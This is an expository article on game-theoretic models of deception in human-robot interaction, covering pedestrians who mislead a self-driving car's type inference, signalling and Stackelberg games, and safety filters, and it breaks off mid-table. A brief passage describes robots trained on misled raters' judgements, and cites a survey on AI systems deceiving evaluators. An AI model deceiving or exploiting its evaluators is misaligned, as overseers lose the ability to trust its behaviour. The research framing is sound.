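# Deception in human-robot interaction: game-theoretic models for robots that learn from people

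## How people and robots can mislead each other

Human-robot interaction studies robots that work among people, such as self-driving cars, robot arms on assembly lines and machines in warehouses. These robots have to act on facts about people that sensors can't measure directly, such as where someone is heading or whether they will give way, so they estimate them from how people behave. Someone can make these estimates wrong by behaving misleadingly on purpose. A robot's movements can also mislead the people who judge it by them. Researchers study both problems with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose.

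In *Deception Game*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) simulated a self-driving car approaching a person who has begun to cross the road. The car can measure the person's position and speed, but it cannot tell whether the person is on foot or on a Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle that the rider stands on. In the model, a pedestrian can move across the road in either direction at up to 2 metres per second, while a rider can move in only one direction but at up to 8 metres per second. A pedestrian therefore needs more than two seconds to cover five metres, and a rider can do it in well under one. In one trial, a program that had learned to make the car fail controlled the simulated person. For the first 4.4 seconds, it switched between a pedestrian's movements and a rider's to hide which one the person was.

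### Types, beliefs and evidence

Game theorists call the hidden fact about an agent its *type*. The person's type here is pedestrian or rider, and in a fuller version it also includes which of nine points along the roadside the person is making for. A *belief* is the set of probabilities that the car assigns to the possible types, say 50% pedestrian and 50% rider. The *learning dynamics* are the rule that changes the belief after each observation. The usual rule is Bayesian updating:

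$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto P(u_t \mid x_t, \theta)\; b_t(\theta)$$

For each type θ, the car multiplies its old belief by the probability that someone of that type would make the movement *u* it has just seen in situation *x*. It then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. A movement that fits a type well raises the car's belief in that type.

Hu and colleagues centre each type's expected movement on the middle of its range, which is 0 for the pedestrian and 4 metres per second for the rider. If, for illustration, both types scatter around those centres with a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, and the car starts from even odds, a rider who crosses at 1 metre per second raises the car's belief that they are a pedestrian to 73%. If the rider then does 3 metres per second, equally strong evidence in the other direction returns the belief to 50%. Someone can also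 keep the car uncertain without alternating speeds, by crossing at a steady 2 metres per second. That speed is equally likely from either type, so the car learns nothing about which type they are, however long it observes them.

### Who misleads whom

At the crossing, a robot car is learning about a person, who misleads it into a false belief. The encounter lasts seconds, and the result is a crash or a car that does not move.

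A robot can also mislead a person. In that case, the robot has the hidden type and the person has to infer it. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) studies a person and a robot arm building a tower of blocks together. The arm may be able to reach every block or only the small ones nearby, and the person has to work out which from the blocks it picks. Although the arm wants the same tower as the person, the best arm is sometimes opaque, meaning that people can't tell its type from its actions. The paper contrasts this with earlier work in which a self-driving car and a human driver compete to get through an intersection first, and the car makes misleading moves so that the driver yields. *Deception in HRI and its Implications* (Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, 2025) reviews 16 studies of robots deceiving people and reports effects ranging from eroded trust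 to better engagement and performance.

Finally, engineers may train a robot on the judgement of misled people. Suppose raters score clips of the crossing from a camera angle that hides how narrowly the car passed the pedestrian. They rate near misses as smooth driving, and training strengthens whatever behaviour produced them. The raters hold the false belief, which can arise without anyone at the roadside deceiving anyone, and the harm appears later in how the robot drives. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey mostly about language models, counts evaluators among the parties that an AI system can deceive, along with users and other AI systems.

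### The encounter as a game

A *policy* is a rule that turns what an agent knows into an action, such as "brake while the probability of a rider is above 20%" for the car. A *payoff* is a number that scores the outcome for one agent. The car's payoff might be its smallest safety margin during the encounter. A negative margin means that the car entered the *failure set*, the physical states it must never reach, which here are collisions and positions off the road.

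An *equilibrium* is a combination of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Suppose the car slows whenever it is unsure, and the person keeps it unsure. These policies form an equilibrium if slowing is the car's best reply to such a person and staying ambiguous is the person's best reply to such a car. When types are hidden, each agent's policy must be the best reply on average over the types it considers possible, weighted by how likely it believes each type is. Game theorists call this a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

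In a *zero-sum game*, one side's gain is the other side's loss. The crossing becomes zero-sum if the person's score rises as the car gets into more danger. Hardly anyone wants a car to hit them, but the analyst treats the person as an *opponent*, an agent that acts as if it wanted the robot to fail, because a car that can cope with the worst a person could do can also cope with ordinary pedestrians. In a *shared-payoff game*, both agents get the same score, as when the car and the person care only that everyone gets across quickly and unhurt. Most encounters on a real road fall between the two, because both parties want to avoid a crash but each would like to go first.

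*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) describes a *safety filter* that monitors the actions the robot's ordinary policy proposes and changes one only when it could lead to failure. For example, if a car's driving policy proposes to hold its speed, the filter allows this for a pedestrian but brakes for a rider who could still reach the car's path.

### What counts as deception

Deception means acting so that another agent forms or keeps a false or needlessly uncertain belief, because that belief benefits the deceiver. If the car's software mistakes a shadow for a Segway, that is an error, and jitter in the speed readings is noise. Neither is deception, because neither occurs in order to benefit someone. A person who crosses without signalling where they are going keeps a secret but doesn't deceive the car, because they would walk the same way if it weren't there. A person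 who steps out boldly to make the car stop influences it without deceiving it, because the car stops on the true belief that someone is in the road.

Chen and colleagues propose ways to tell deception from accident without access to anyone's mind. Deceptive behaviour becomes more likely as the deceiver gains more from it, and it recurs in similar situations. It also measurably changes what the other party believes and does, which an experimenter can check by intervening.

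"Needlessly uncertain" is the contestable part of the definition. A rider who crosses at a steady 2 metres per second leaves the car's belief at even odds and never pushes it towards the wrong answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* reports that some philosophers count preventing a true belief as "negative deception", while others call it keeping someone in the dark. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, take the stricter view that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate. By that test, a rider who slows to 1 metre per second misleads the car at that moment, but one who holds a steady 2 does not. This distinction is awkward for road safety, since the car may fail to identify either rider in time. Hu and colleagues call deliberate ambiguity deceptive, which seems right for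 their purposes.

The accuracy test does correct a mistake by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, whose game-theoretic account Fallis and Lewis criticise. Skyrms counted a signal as misleading whenever it raised the probability of anything false. But suppose a signal lets the car correctly rule out three of the nine destinations. The probability of each remaining one rises from 1/9 to 1/6. Five of those six are false, so Skyrms would call the signal misleading, even though the car is now better informed.

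Writers also disagree about whether deception requires intent. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Without the requirement of intent, a trick of the light can deceive, and so can a friend who passes on an honest mistake. Some philosophers accept this result, but many do not.

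Game models define deception by the sender's incentive to mislead, whereas the traditional definition requires intent. Fallis and Lewis explain that the intent requirement was meant to exclude accidents, and that requiring a benefit to the sender excludes them too. If misleading others benefits the sender, some mechanism such as natural selection or learning will keep producing it. This definition covers fireflies and butterflies, which mislead other animals without intending anything, as well as a driving policy trained by trial and error, whose intentions, if it has any, nobody can inspect.

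Whether a misleading signal benefits its sender, however, depends on the baseline. In one of Fallis and Lewis's games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4, compared with 0 if the receiver knew the truth, but an uninformative signal would have earned 12. Nothing in that game need reinforce the misleading signal, and they conclude that it could be a mere accident. An analyst who writes down payoffs for a person at the crossing therefore has to compare misleading with giving nothing away as well as with being open.

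Not everyone accepts defining deception by benefit instead of intent. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, argues that such definitions label some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive. *Deception as Mimicry* argues that signalling games are partly to blame because they lead philosophers to the wrong kind of definition. Chen and colleagues object that game-theoretic accounts assume full rationality and so overlook misleading behaviour that comes from quirks of training. Their objection applies well to robots that learn from human ratings, but it matters much less at the crossing, where the analyst wants the worst case and so assumes a perfectly rational opponent.

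### Why learning creates the opening

If the car never updates its belief about a person's type, the person cannot mislead it about their type by walking differently. But the car then has to follow a *robust policy*, which guards against every type at all times. It must allow for anyone near the road setting off at 8 metres per second, even a man who has been walking slowly along the verge for a minute, so it may never find a gap it can take. In Hu's simulations of the crossing, a car whose safety filter ignored learning finished within ten seconds in 37.6% of trials, compared with 99.8% for a car whose filter took learning into account.

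Hu and colleagues get this improvement by letting the car ignore any type whose probability falls below a threshold, which is 20% in their crossing example. The car starts guarding against that type again if its probability recovers. A car that is 85% sure of a pedestrian's type can plan around 2 metres per second. With a threshold of zero, the car would never ignore a type, so it would follow the robust policy.

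The person's movements determine how much protection the car maintains. A deceiver can exploit this by holding the car's belief near even odds, so that the car must keep considering both types and takes longer to commit itself. Hu found that the simulated opponent learned to do this. It is worse if the person can act as a type that the car has already set aside, because the car is then unprotected against what the person actually does.

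Hu and colleagues measured that risk in two versions of the crossing. In the small version, which they could solve almost exactly, the robust car never failed in 1,000 trials and took 6.3 seconds on average. The learning car took 4.7 seconds and never failed either, as long as the person kept to types above the threshold. When the person could act as types to which the car assigned a probability of as little as 5%, it failed in 3.3% of trials. In the larger version, they had to approximate both policies with neural networks, and both cars sometimes failed even when the person kept to the assumption. The robust car failed in 22.3% of those trials and the learning car in 5.7%. When the person was free to break the assumption, the learning car failed more often, in 36.4% of trials compared with 8.1% for the robust car.

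## Deciding whether to model deception, and as which game

Many robots never meet anyone who has a reason to deceive them, so a designer should check whether a situation rewards deception before modeling it as a game. Wagner and Arkin's test in *Acting Deceptively* was devised for a robot deciding whether to deceive someone, but a designer can also apply it with a person as the potential deceiver.

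Wagner and Arkin define deception as a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator, and they draw two conditions from this. The agents' interests must conflict, since otherwise the deceiver would do just as well by telling the truth. The deceiver's outcome must also depend on what the other agent does, or the deceiver would gain nothing by changing that agent's mind.

To apply the test, the robot lists both agents' payoffs for every combination of actions and computes two numbers from them. *Interdependence* measures how much each agent's payoff depends on the other's choice. *Correspondence* measures how far the payoffs rise and fall together, from −1 for pure opponents to 1 for perfect teammates. The algorithm recommends deception if interdependence is above one threshold and correspondence is below another. Wagner and Arkin used 0.49 and −0.33 in their examples, but the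 right values depend on the application.

Wagner and Arkin ran the algorithm on five standard games. It recommended deception in a purely competitive game and in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. It advised against deception in a cooperative game and in one where both sides do best by trusting each other. Chicken, in which two agents head for the same space and each can give way or press on, was a borderline case. Each agent would like the other to give way, but both do worst if neither does. Correspondence is 0.2 in Wagner and Arkin's example, which is too high for the algorithm to recommend deception, but they note that a large enough reward for pressing on would change the result. Crossings and merges are games of Chicken, so the test gives the designer of a road robot little guidance without payoffs for the particular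 junction.

Wagner and Arkin also generated 1,000 random two-action games, of which 19.1% met both conditions. A simulated agent that deceived only in those games earned significantly more than one that never deceived, even when a fifth of its attempts failed. Wagner and Arkin assumed that the deceiver could make the other agent see false payoffs, so the simulation measures the benefit of successful deception but not the difficulty of achieving it.

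The conflict condition can miss cases of deception. The robot arm that Sagheb and colleagues studied has the same target tower as its human partner, yet it sometimes does best by hiding its type. Shared-payoff games like this one need a separate check for deception.

### Hide-and-seek

A deceiver also needs a signal that the other agent will notice and believe. Wagner and Arkin studied this with a simulated game in which one robot hides in one of three corridors and another searches only one of them. The hider can leave a false heat source, sound or set of tracks. It first works out a set of false payoffs for the seeker to believe, in which searching the corridor where it is hiding looks worse than it is and searching the others looks better. It then predicts how each signal would change the seeker's beliefs and uses the one that would bring them closest to those false payoffs.

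The seekers had different combinations of heat, sound and vision sensors. The hider escaped in 78% of runs when it knew nothing about the seeker's sensors, and in 95% when it could ask about all three. A seeker guessing at random would miss the hider about two times in three. A person who knows what a robot can sense should likewise find the robot easier to deceive.

Wagner and Arkin then tried the idea on small wheeled robots. Coloured markers stood along the routes to three hiding places, and the markers a robot knocked over were a clue to where it had gone. The hider and the seeker each drove to every hiding place ten times to learn which markers usually fell. In the trials, the hider set off towards one place, knocked over the markers associated with it, and then went to another.

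The deception worked in 15 of 20 trials. That is weak evidence by itself, because a seeker guessing at random would choose the wrong place in at least 15 trials about 30% of the time. The 13 trials in which the hider knocked over the intended markers are stronger evidence. The seeker went to the wrong place in all of them, which had about a 1 in 200 chance of happening by luck. All five failures were among the seven trials in which the hider knocked over the wrong markers.

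However, this seeker treated the markers as reliable, without accounting for possible deception, and neither robot changed its approach from one trial to the next.

### Do people exploit cautious machines?

A pedestrian in a hurry and a car that always stops meet both of Wagner and Arkin's conditions. The pedestrian wants to go first, and whether they can do so safely depends on the car. The urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball analysed this encounter as a game of Chicken in 2016. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, pedestrians in the model give way to ordinary cars but cross in front of self-driving ones, because they know that a self-driving car will follow the law and has no driver who could be drunk or distracted. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball compares the passenger's experience to "driving down a street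 filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

Millard-Ball predicted this from theory and had not tested it. The prediction also assumes that pedestrians can tell which cars are automated, as The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* points out. While human-driven and automated cars share the road, a pedestrian who can't tell them apart may still wait.

A pedestrian who steps out in front of a car that will certainly stop is exploiting the car without deceiving it. But a car that reliably stops also makes bluffing easy, because someone who would never risk being hit can act as if they are about to step out, and the car has to respond as if they will.

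Charles Fox and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2018 with a model called Sequential Chicken. A pedestrian and a vehicle approach the point where their paths cross, which the model divides into squares. On each turn they simultaneously choose to move one square (slow) or two (fast). The model measures everything in seconds, including the cost of a collision, so it expresses how much time someone would give up to avoid one. If the vehicle is *y* squares from the crossing point and the pedestrian is *x* squares away, the value *V* of the position at turn *t* is the equilibrium value of a small game whose four outcomes are the possible next positions:

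$$V_t(y, x) = \underset{m,\,n \,\in\, \{1,2\}}{\mathrm{Eq}}\; V_{t+1}(y - m,\; x - n)$$

*m* and *n* are the numbers of squares that the vehicle and the pedestrian move, and Eq is the equilibrium value over their choices. A computer solves this backwards from the crossing point. In equilibrium, both sides become more likely to slow down as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to. The small chance that the vehicle won't yield stops the pedestrian from walking out every time. The contest ends once one side slows and the other doesn't, and the faster one goes first.

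*Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020), a survey, describes early laboratory studies in which pedestrians played Sequential Chicken with each other and researchers fitted the model to their choices. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) asked 27 people to make 20 crossings each in front of a real one-passenger car that used the game to decide when to slow down. For safety, the car's top speed was 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to take small steps so that they slowed by a similar factor. A passenger could cut the power at any time, in which case the participant counted as "dead" and failed the crossing.

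Participants yielded more as they got closer, much as the model predicts. They went first in 57% of the contested situations, but that figure is a poor measure of how assertive people are, because the experimenter moved the car's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close. The model fitted best when it treated a collision as only as bad as a three-second delay, whereas people would presumably accept a delay of millions of seconds to avoid a real crash. Soni and Fox suggest that the low speeds and the safety passenger reduced people's fear, and that participants were partly avoiding the discomfort of a vehicle coming too close.

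The passenger made three emergency stops. The participants involved all said afterwards that they had been testing the safety operator and would have been less aggressive without one. This is the study's most direct evidence that people exploit a guaranteed stop, but it comes from only three incidents. The vehicle did not always yield, so the experiment as a whole did not test how people treat a vehicle that always yields.

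Neither Millard-Ball's model nor this experiment measures how often people bluff in ordinary traffic. A company that already runs cautious vehicles could search its logs for people who approach as if to cross, make the vehicle brake, and then stay where they are. It could also check whether people who meet the vehicles every day do this more often than newcomers.

### When one signal decides the encounter

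A designer who has reason to expect deception next chooses which game to use. A *signalling game* fits if the person sends one signal and the robot responds once. The person, as sender, knows something that the robot, as receiver, does not, and the robot sees only the signal before acting. The usual solution is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each player's policy is a best reply to the other's given their beliefs, and those beliefs follow from the policies by Bayesian updating wherever possible. Unlike Wagner and Arkin's seeker, the receiver therefore allows for the sender's reasons to lie.

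Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*, analyse a version in which the hidden fact is a number θ between a minimum and a maximum. Suppose that θ is the gap a driver needs in order to merge, on a scale from 0 to 1. The driver behaves as if they needed a gap *r*, and the robot leaves a gap *a*. The robot's cost is (*a* − θ)², so it does best by leaving exactly the gap that the driver needs. The driver's cost is

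$$(a - (\theta + b))^2 + k\,(r - \theta)^2$$

Here *b* is the extra room that the driver would like, which measures the conflict of interest, and *k* sets the cost of exaggerating.

Zhang and Zhu find that drivers who need small gaps exaggerate, but by a predictable amount. The robot can work backwards from their behaviour to the truth, so their exaggeration fools nobody. This stops working higher up the scale, because no behaviour can suggest a gap larger than 1. Drivers who need large gaps all behave as if they needed the largest one, and the robot can no longer tell them apart exactly. If all gaps are equally likely, the robot can recover the truth at most up to

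$$\hat\theta = 1 - \frac{b}{k}\left(1 - e^{-k/b}\right)$$

With *b* = 1/8 and *k* = 0.1, the limit is 0.31. If exaggerating becomes ten times as costly, the limit rises to 0.875. Making a signal more costly to fake therefore widens the range over which the robot can interpret it, even though drivers still exaggerate.

The receiver can also gather its own evidence. In one of Zhang and Zhu's numerical examples, evidence that is right 90% of the time cuts the receiver's expected cost from 0.04 to 0.02. A merging robot could get such evidence from a second camera or a record of how the driver treated the previous car.

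### A merge, worked through

An example with invented payoffs shows the effect on trust. A robot wants to merge ahead of a driver. It gains 2 if it goes and the driver gives way, loses 10 if it goes and the driver doesn't, and gets 0 if it yields. One driver in ten is pushy, meaning they always accelerate and never give way. The other nine are cautious. A cautious driver gains 3 if the robot yields and 0 if it goes. They can feign pushiness by accelerating, which lowers their payoff by 1, but they will still give way if the robot goes.

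If a driver doesn't accelerate, they must be cautious, so the robot goes and gains 2. If a driver does accelerate, let *p* be the robot's belief that they are pushy. Going is then worth

$$2(1-p) - 10p = 2 - 12p$$

This is zero when *p* = 1/6. The robot should go if its belief is lower than that and yield if it is higher.

Suppose no cautious driver feigned. Everyone who accelerated would be pushy, so the robot would always yield to them. A cautious driver who feigned would then lose 1 but gain 3, so all cautious drivers would start feigning. But if they all feigned, only one accelerating driver in ten would be pushy. The robot would go every time, and drivers who feigned would lose 1 and gain nothing. Neither situation can last, so in equilibrium only some cautious drivers feign.

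They feign just often enough to leave the robot indifferent between going and yielding. If a share *q* of them feigns, the belief after seeing acceleration is

$$p = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9q}$$

Setting this to 1/6 gives *q* = 5/9, or about 56%. Out of every 100 drivers, 50 cautious ones and 10 pushy ones then accelerate, so 1/6 of the drivers who accelerate are pushy.

The robot must in turn yield just often enough to leave cautious drivers indifferent about feigning. If it yields to accelerating drivers with probability *y*, feigning earns 3*y* − 1 on average. This is zero when *y* = 1/3, so the robot yields to one in three accelerating drivers.

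Among honest drivers, acceleration would raise the robot's belief that a driver is pushy from 10% to 100%. Here it raises the belief only to about 17%, because five out of six accelerating drivers are bluffing. Not accelerating is still a completely reliable sign of caution, since nobody gains by pretending to be cautious. So a robot should judge each signal by who would gain from faking it, and it may be right to trust one of a driver's movements fully and heavily discount another.

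The bluffing is also wasteful. If drivers were honest, the robot would gain 180 over 100 merges by going ahead of the 90 cautious drivers and yielding to the other 10. In equilibrium it gains only 80: it goes ahead of the 40 drivers who don't accelerate and breaks even on the other 60. It would also gain 80 by ignoring the signal and always going, so observing acceleration no longer helps it. The cautious drivers don't benefit from bluffing either, because the merges they win only offset what they lose by feigning.

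If feigning lowered a driver's payoff by 2 instead of 1, just as many drivers would feign, because the share who feign depends on the robot's payoffs, not the drivers'. The robot would change its behavior instead, yielding two times in three. Drivers would stop feigning only if it lowered their payoff by more than 3.

The size of the robot's possible loss matters more. In the equilibrium above, the robot goes against a pushy driver in about 7 of every 100 merges. That may be tolerable if the loss of 10 stands for hard braking, but not if it stands for a crash. If the loss were 20, the robot would yield whenever it believed the probability that the driver was pushy exceeded 1/11. One driver in ten is pushy, so the robot would yield to everyone who accelerated. Every cautious driver would then accelerate, and the robot would never go first. A robot that assigns a realistic loss to crashes can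 therefore be exploited in the way Millard-Ball predicts, even if it reasons perfectly about the bluff.

The calculation assumes that drivers know how often the robot yields and that both sides reason all the way to equilibrium. These assumptions are more plausible for commuters who meet the same fleet every day than for a driver who has never seen such a robot. That driver would need a different model, because they can reason only a limited number of steps about the robot's strategy.

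### Deception over many moves

Most encounters involve more than one signal. A robot may watch someone for several seconds, and its own movements affect what they do next. *Dynamic Games of Asymmetric Information for Deceptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) models this as a multi-stage game of incomplete information, in which any number of robots move over a fixed number of stages. Each robot knows its own type and updates its belief about the others' types after every stage, based on how they have moved.

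In one case study, a drone (the evader) is heading for one of two harbours, and another drone (the pursuer) tries to be near the evader at the end of 40 stages. The pursuer doesn't know which harbour the evader has chosen, and in one version the evader doesn't know how manoeuvrable the pursuer is. The evader first heads between the two harbours, then turns towards its real target about halfway through, because a later turn would take too much effort.

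Huang and Zhu compare three ways for the pursuer to respond. It can plan its route using its current belief about the target, copy the evader's path one stage behind, or wait until it is sure of the target. Planning with the current belief incurred the smallest penalty, while the penalty for waiting grew exponentially with the time needed to identify the target. This is evidence against having a robot that watches people stand still until their intentions are clear.

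When the pursuer's initial belief was not too far from the truth, updating it through learning lowered costs for both the pursuer and the evader. Counter-deception helped a sluggish pursuer that passed itself off as agile, but an agile pursuer gained nothing by seeming sluggish.

Huang and Zhu summarise the effect of hidden types with a *price of deception*:

$$p_d = \frac{\sum_i \eta_i \hat V_i + \eta_0}{\sum_i \eta_i \bar V_i + \eta_0}$$

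Here $\hat V_i$ is robot *i*'s cost when everyone's type is public, and $\bar V_i$ is its cost when types are hidden. The weights $\eta_i$ set how much each robot matters, and $\eta_0$ is a positive constant. The name is misleading, because a price above 1 means that hiding types *lowered* the total cost, which Huang and Zhu found can happen.

The total can also improve while one player's cost rises. Suppose that the pursuer's cost is 40 and the evader's is 80 when types are public, and that both are 50 when types are hidden. With equal weights and a negligible constant, the price of deception is 1.2, which indicates an overall improvement even though the pursuer's cost has risen by a quarter. A designer who cares about one robot, or about the person it meets, should look at each cost separately.

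In the full solution, each player would plan for how every future observation could change everyone's beliefs. This is hard to compute, so Huang and Zhu solve a simpler version in which each player plans as if beliefs will not change, takes one step, updates its beliefs and plans again. With linear motion and quadratic costs, the best action at each stage has an explicit formula that a robot can evaluate as it moves.

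The drawback of this simplification for studying deception is that no player plans to change another's beliefs. The evader takes an ambiguous route because Huang and Zhu gave it costs that pull it towards both harbours until the final stage. Their model therefore suits a designer who already knows what form the deception will take and wants a good response. A designer who wants to discover how someone might exploit a robot's learning needs a model in which the opponent accounts for the learning dynamics when planning, as in belief-space safety games.

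### Faking preferences to a robot that learns

A designer may not know people's payoffs. A fleet might estimate what drivers want from how they respond to it, and then settle on a policy. This is a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader (the fleet) commits to a strategy, and a follower (a driver) with private preferences sees it and chooses the best reply. The usual solution is a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, the commitment that gives the leader the highest payoff when the follower replies in their own interest and breaks ties in the leader's favour. If the leader has to learn the follower's preferences, the follower can respond as if they had different ones.

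*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a ranger who can patrol only one of two areas and a poacher who attacks one of them. Type A poachers value area 1 highly, and type B poachers value both areas equally. The ranger does best against type A by patrolling area 1 three-quarters of the time, and against type B by splitting patrols evenly. A type A poacher who always behaves like type B gets the ranger to split patrols evenly, which raises the poacher's average payoff from 0 to 1 and lowers the ranger's from 1/2 to 0.

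*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) explains why a leader can't detect this strategy by observation alone. A follower who keeps behaving like the type they feign, even after the leader has settled on a policy, is indistinguishable from one who really is that type.

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) show in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that a follower can fake preferences to steer the leader to any outcome that gives the leader at least its *maximin* payoff, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. The follower can also efficiently compute which preferences to fake.

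The effect can be large, as in one of their small games. A contractor can unload at a robot's bay or go elsewhere. The robot's owner gains 1 if the contractor uses the bay and the robot insists on going first, and 0 otherwise. The contractor gains 1 if they use the bay and the robot waits, 0 if they use it and the robot insists, and 0.1 if they go elsewhere. The robot does best by insisting 90% of the time, the highest rate at which the contractor will still use the bay. But if the contractor always behaves as if going elsewhere were worth 0.99, the robot learns to insist only 1% of the time. The contractor's average payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.99, and the owner's falls from 0.9 to 0.01.

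The leader also has some protection, because a follower who keeps up the deception cannot push the leader's payoff below the maximin payoff that a robust policy would have guaranteed. In the bay example that guarantee is 0, because the contractor can always go elsewhere, so it protects the leader very little. A designer should therefore calculate the robust policy's payoff before letting a robot learn from people who might gain by misleading it.

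The leader can do better by removing the reason to lie. Gan and colleagues let the ranger commit in advance to a menu of patrol strategies, one for each type that a poacher might appear to be. The ranger keeps both strategies from before, except that against apparent type B poachers it now patrols area 1 just over half the time. Genuine type B poachers then prefer area 2, so a type A poacher posing as type B must also attack area 2, and loses money by doing so. Averaged over both types, the ranger earns 0.2475, compared with 0.25 if poachers were honest and 0 if the ranger ignored the deception.

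Gan and colleagues prove that finding even a rough approximation of the best menu is computationally intractable in the worst case. The problem becomes tractable if the leader can randomise over strategies for each type and considers only menus that give nobody a reason to lie.

Commitment helps at the merge too. Suppose the robot's makers announce that it will yield to accelerating drivers slightly less than one time in three, and drivers believe them. Cautious drivers no longer gain by feigning pushiness, so only pushy drivers accelerate, and the robot's total payoff over 100 merges is about 113 instead of 80. But even though acceleration now identifies a driver as pushy, the robot must still go about two times in three, because cautious drivers would start feigning again if it always yielded. Going anyway may be acceptable if the worst outcome is hard braking, but no responsible designer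 could carry out the threat if the worst outcome is a collision. In that case, the robot needs a policy that stays safe even when people bluff.

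## Computing a safe policy when the person may hide their intentions

A robot that could seriously hurt someone can't respond to a bluff by pressing on, so it needs a policy that avoids a collision even while the other person is misleading it. Hu and colleagues compute such a policy with a method called the Deception Game. The method plans for the worst people could do, so it doesn't need an estimate of what they want. Unlike a robust policy, it considers only actions that fit what the robot has seen so far, and it also plans for the ways a person could exploit that restriction.

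### The safety game without learning

Take a car that learns nothing about the person. Let *x* be the physical state, meaning the positions and motion of the car and the person. The car's action is $u^e$ (*e* for "ego", the engineers' word for the robot they are designing) and the opponent's is $u^o$. A known rule *f* gives the next state:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u^e_t, u^o_t)$$

A function *g*(*x*) gives the safety margin, which is negative inside the failure set. The *safety value* *V*(*x*) is the smallest margin that will occur from state *x* onwards if the car acts as well as it can and the opponent does as much damage as it can. It satisfies the Isaacs equation, named after Rufus Isaacs, who studied such games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s:

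$$V(x) = \min\Big\{ g(x),\; \max_{u^e} \min_{u^o} V\big(f(x,u^e,u^o)\big) \Big\}$$

Read from the inside out, the equation first finds the opponent's most damaging reply to each action the car could take. It then selects the action for which that reply does the least damage. Finally, it keeps the smaller of this result and the present margin, because a car that has already hit someone can't undo the collision. The order of the max and the min favours the opponent, who replies after seeing the car's action.

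Suppose the present margin is 3 metres and the next states have these invented values:

| Car's action | Person stands still | Person walks on | Person crosses at riding speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Hold speed | 3 | 2 | −1 |

The worst result is 1 if the car brakes and −1 if it holds its speed, so it should brake, and the state's value is 1. If the car could rule out riding speed, the worst results would be 1.5 and 2. It should then hold its speed, and the value would be 2. (A full calculation would also change the entries in the table, because they depend on what the person may do later.)

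*V* appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer can set it equal to *g* everywhere, then apply the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. States with a value of zero or more make up the safe set, from which the car can avoid failure whatever the opponent does. Engineers call this kind of calculation Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis.

Avoiding failure doesn't get the car anywhere, so Hu and colleagues add a target, which in their crossing example is a point 85 metres along the road. A second function, $\ell(x)$, is zero or more once the car has reached it:

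$$V(x) = \min\Big\{ g(x),\; \max\big\{ \ell(x),\; \max_{u^e} \min_{u^o} V\big(f(x,u^e,u^o)\big) \big\} \Big\}$$

A value of zero or more now means that the car can reach the target without failing on the way. Hu's later work on safety filters returns to the simpler equation, because a filter only has to prevent failure while the ordinary driving policy handles progress. The step that adds learning is the same for both.

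### Adding the car's belief to the state

The car's belief changes by a fixed rule, just as its position does. Hu and colleagues therefore put both into one joint state, *z* = (*x*, *b*), with one rule for how it changes:

$$z_{t+1} = F(z_t, u^e_t, u^o_t) = \begin{bmatrix} f(x_t, u^e_t, u^o_t) \\ f_L(b_t, y_t) \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $f_L$ is the learning dynamics, such as Bayesian updating, and $y_t$ is what the car observes of the person's action. For a crossing with two types, the joint state has eight numbers: five for the car, two for the person's position, and one for the probability that the person is a pedestrian.

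The idea came from earlier work on prediction. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) combined a person's state with the robot's belief to study how a wrong starting belief distorts the robot's predictions. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) treated the learning rule as a system that the person steers through their behaviour, which let them compute the longest time a person could keep the robot from learning their goal. The robot only watches in that analysis, whereas in the Deception Game it also acts, and its actions can change what the person reveals.

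### Which actions the car guards against

Each type θ has a set of possible actions, $\mathcal{U}^o_\theta$. In the crossing example, a pedestrian's velocity across the road is between −2 and 2 metres per second and a Segway rider's is between −8 and 0, with negative values in the direction riders travel. Both can also drift along the road at up to 0.75 metres per second, so the car cannot infer their type from this motion.

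The *inferred control bound* combines the action sets of all types whose probability is at or above a threshold ε:

$$\widehat{\mathcal{U}}^o(z) = \bigcup_{\theta \,:\, b(\theta) \ge \epsilon_\theta} \mathcal{U}^o_\theta(x)$$

With a threshold of 0.2 and even odds, the car guards against every velocity from −8 to 2. If the Segway's probability falls below 0.2, the car guards only against velocities from −2 to 2. This assumes what Hu and colleagues call the *inference hypothesis*, that the person's next action always belongs to some type the car still considers likely enough.

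With the same illustrative standard deviation of 2 as before, around means of 0 for a pedestrian and −4 for a rider, Bayesian updating reduces to addition. After a step at velocity *u*, the logarithm of the odds that the person is a pedestrian changes by

$$\frac{(u+4)^2 - u^2}{2 \times 2^2} = u + 2$$

A step at −2 adds nothing, a step at −1 adds 1, and a step at −8 subtracts 6. Here is what happens if a rider takes two slow steps and then a fast one:

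| Velocity at this step | Log-odds of pedestrian | Probability of Segway | Velocities guarded against next |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 50% | −8 to 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 27% | −8 to 2 |
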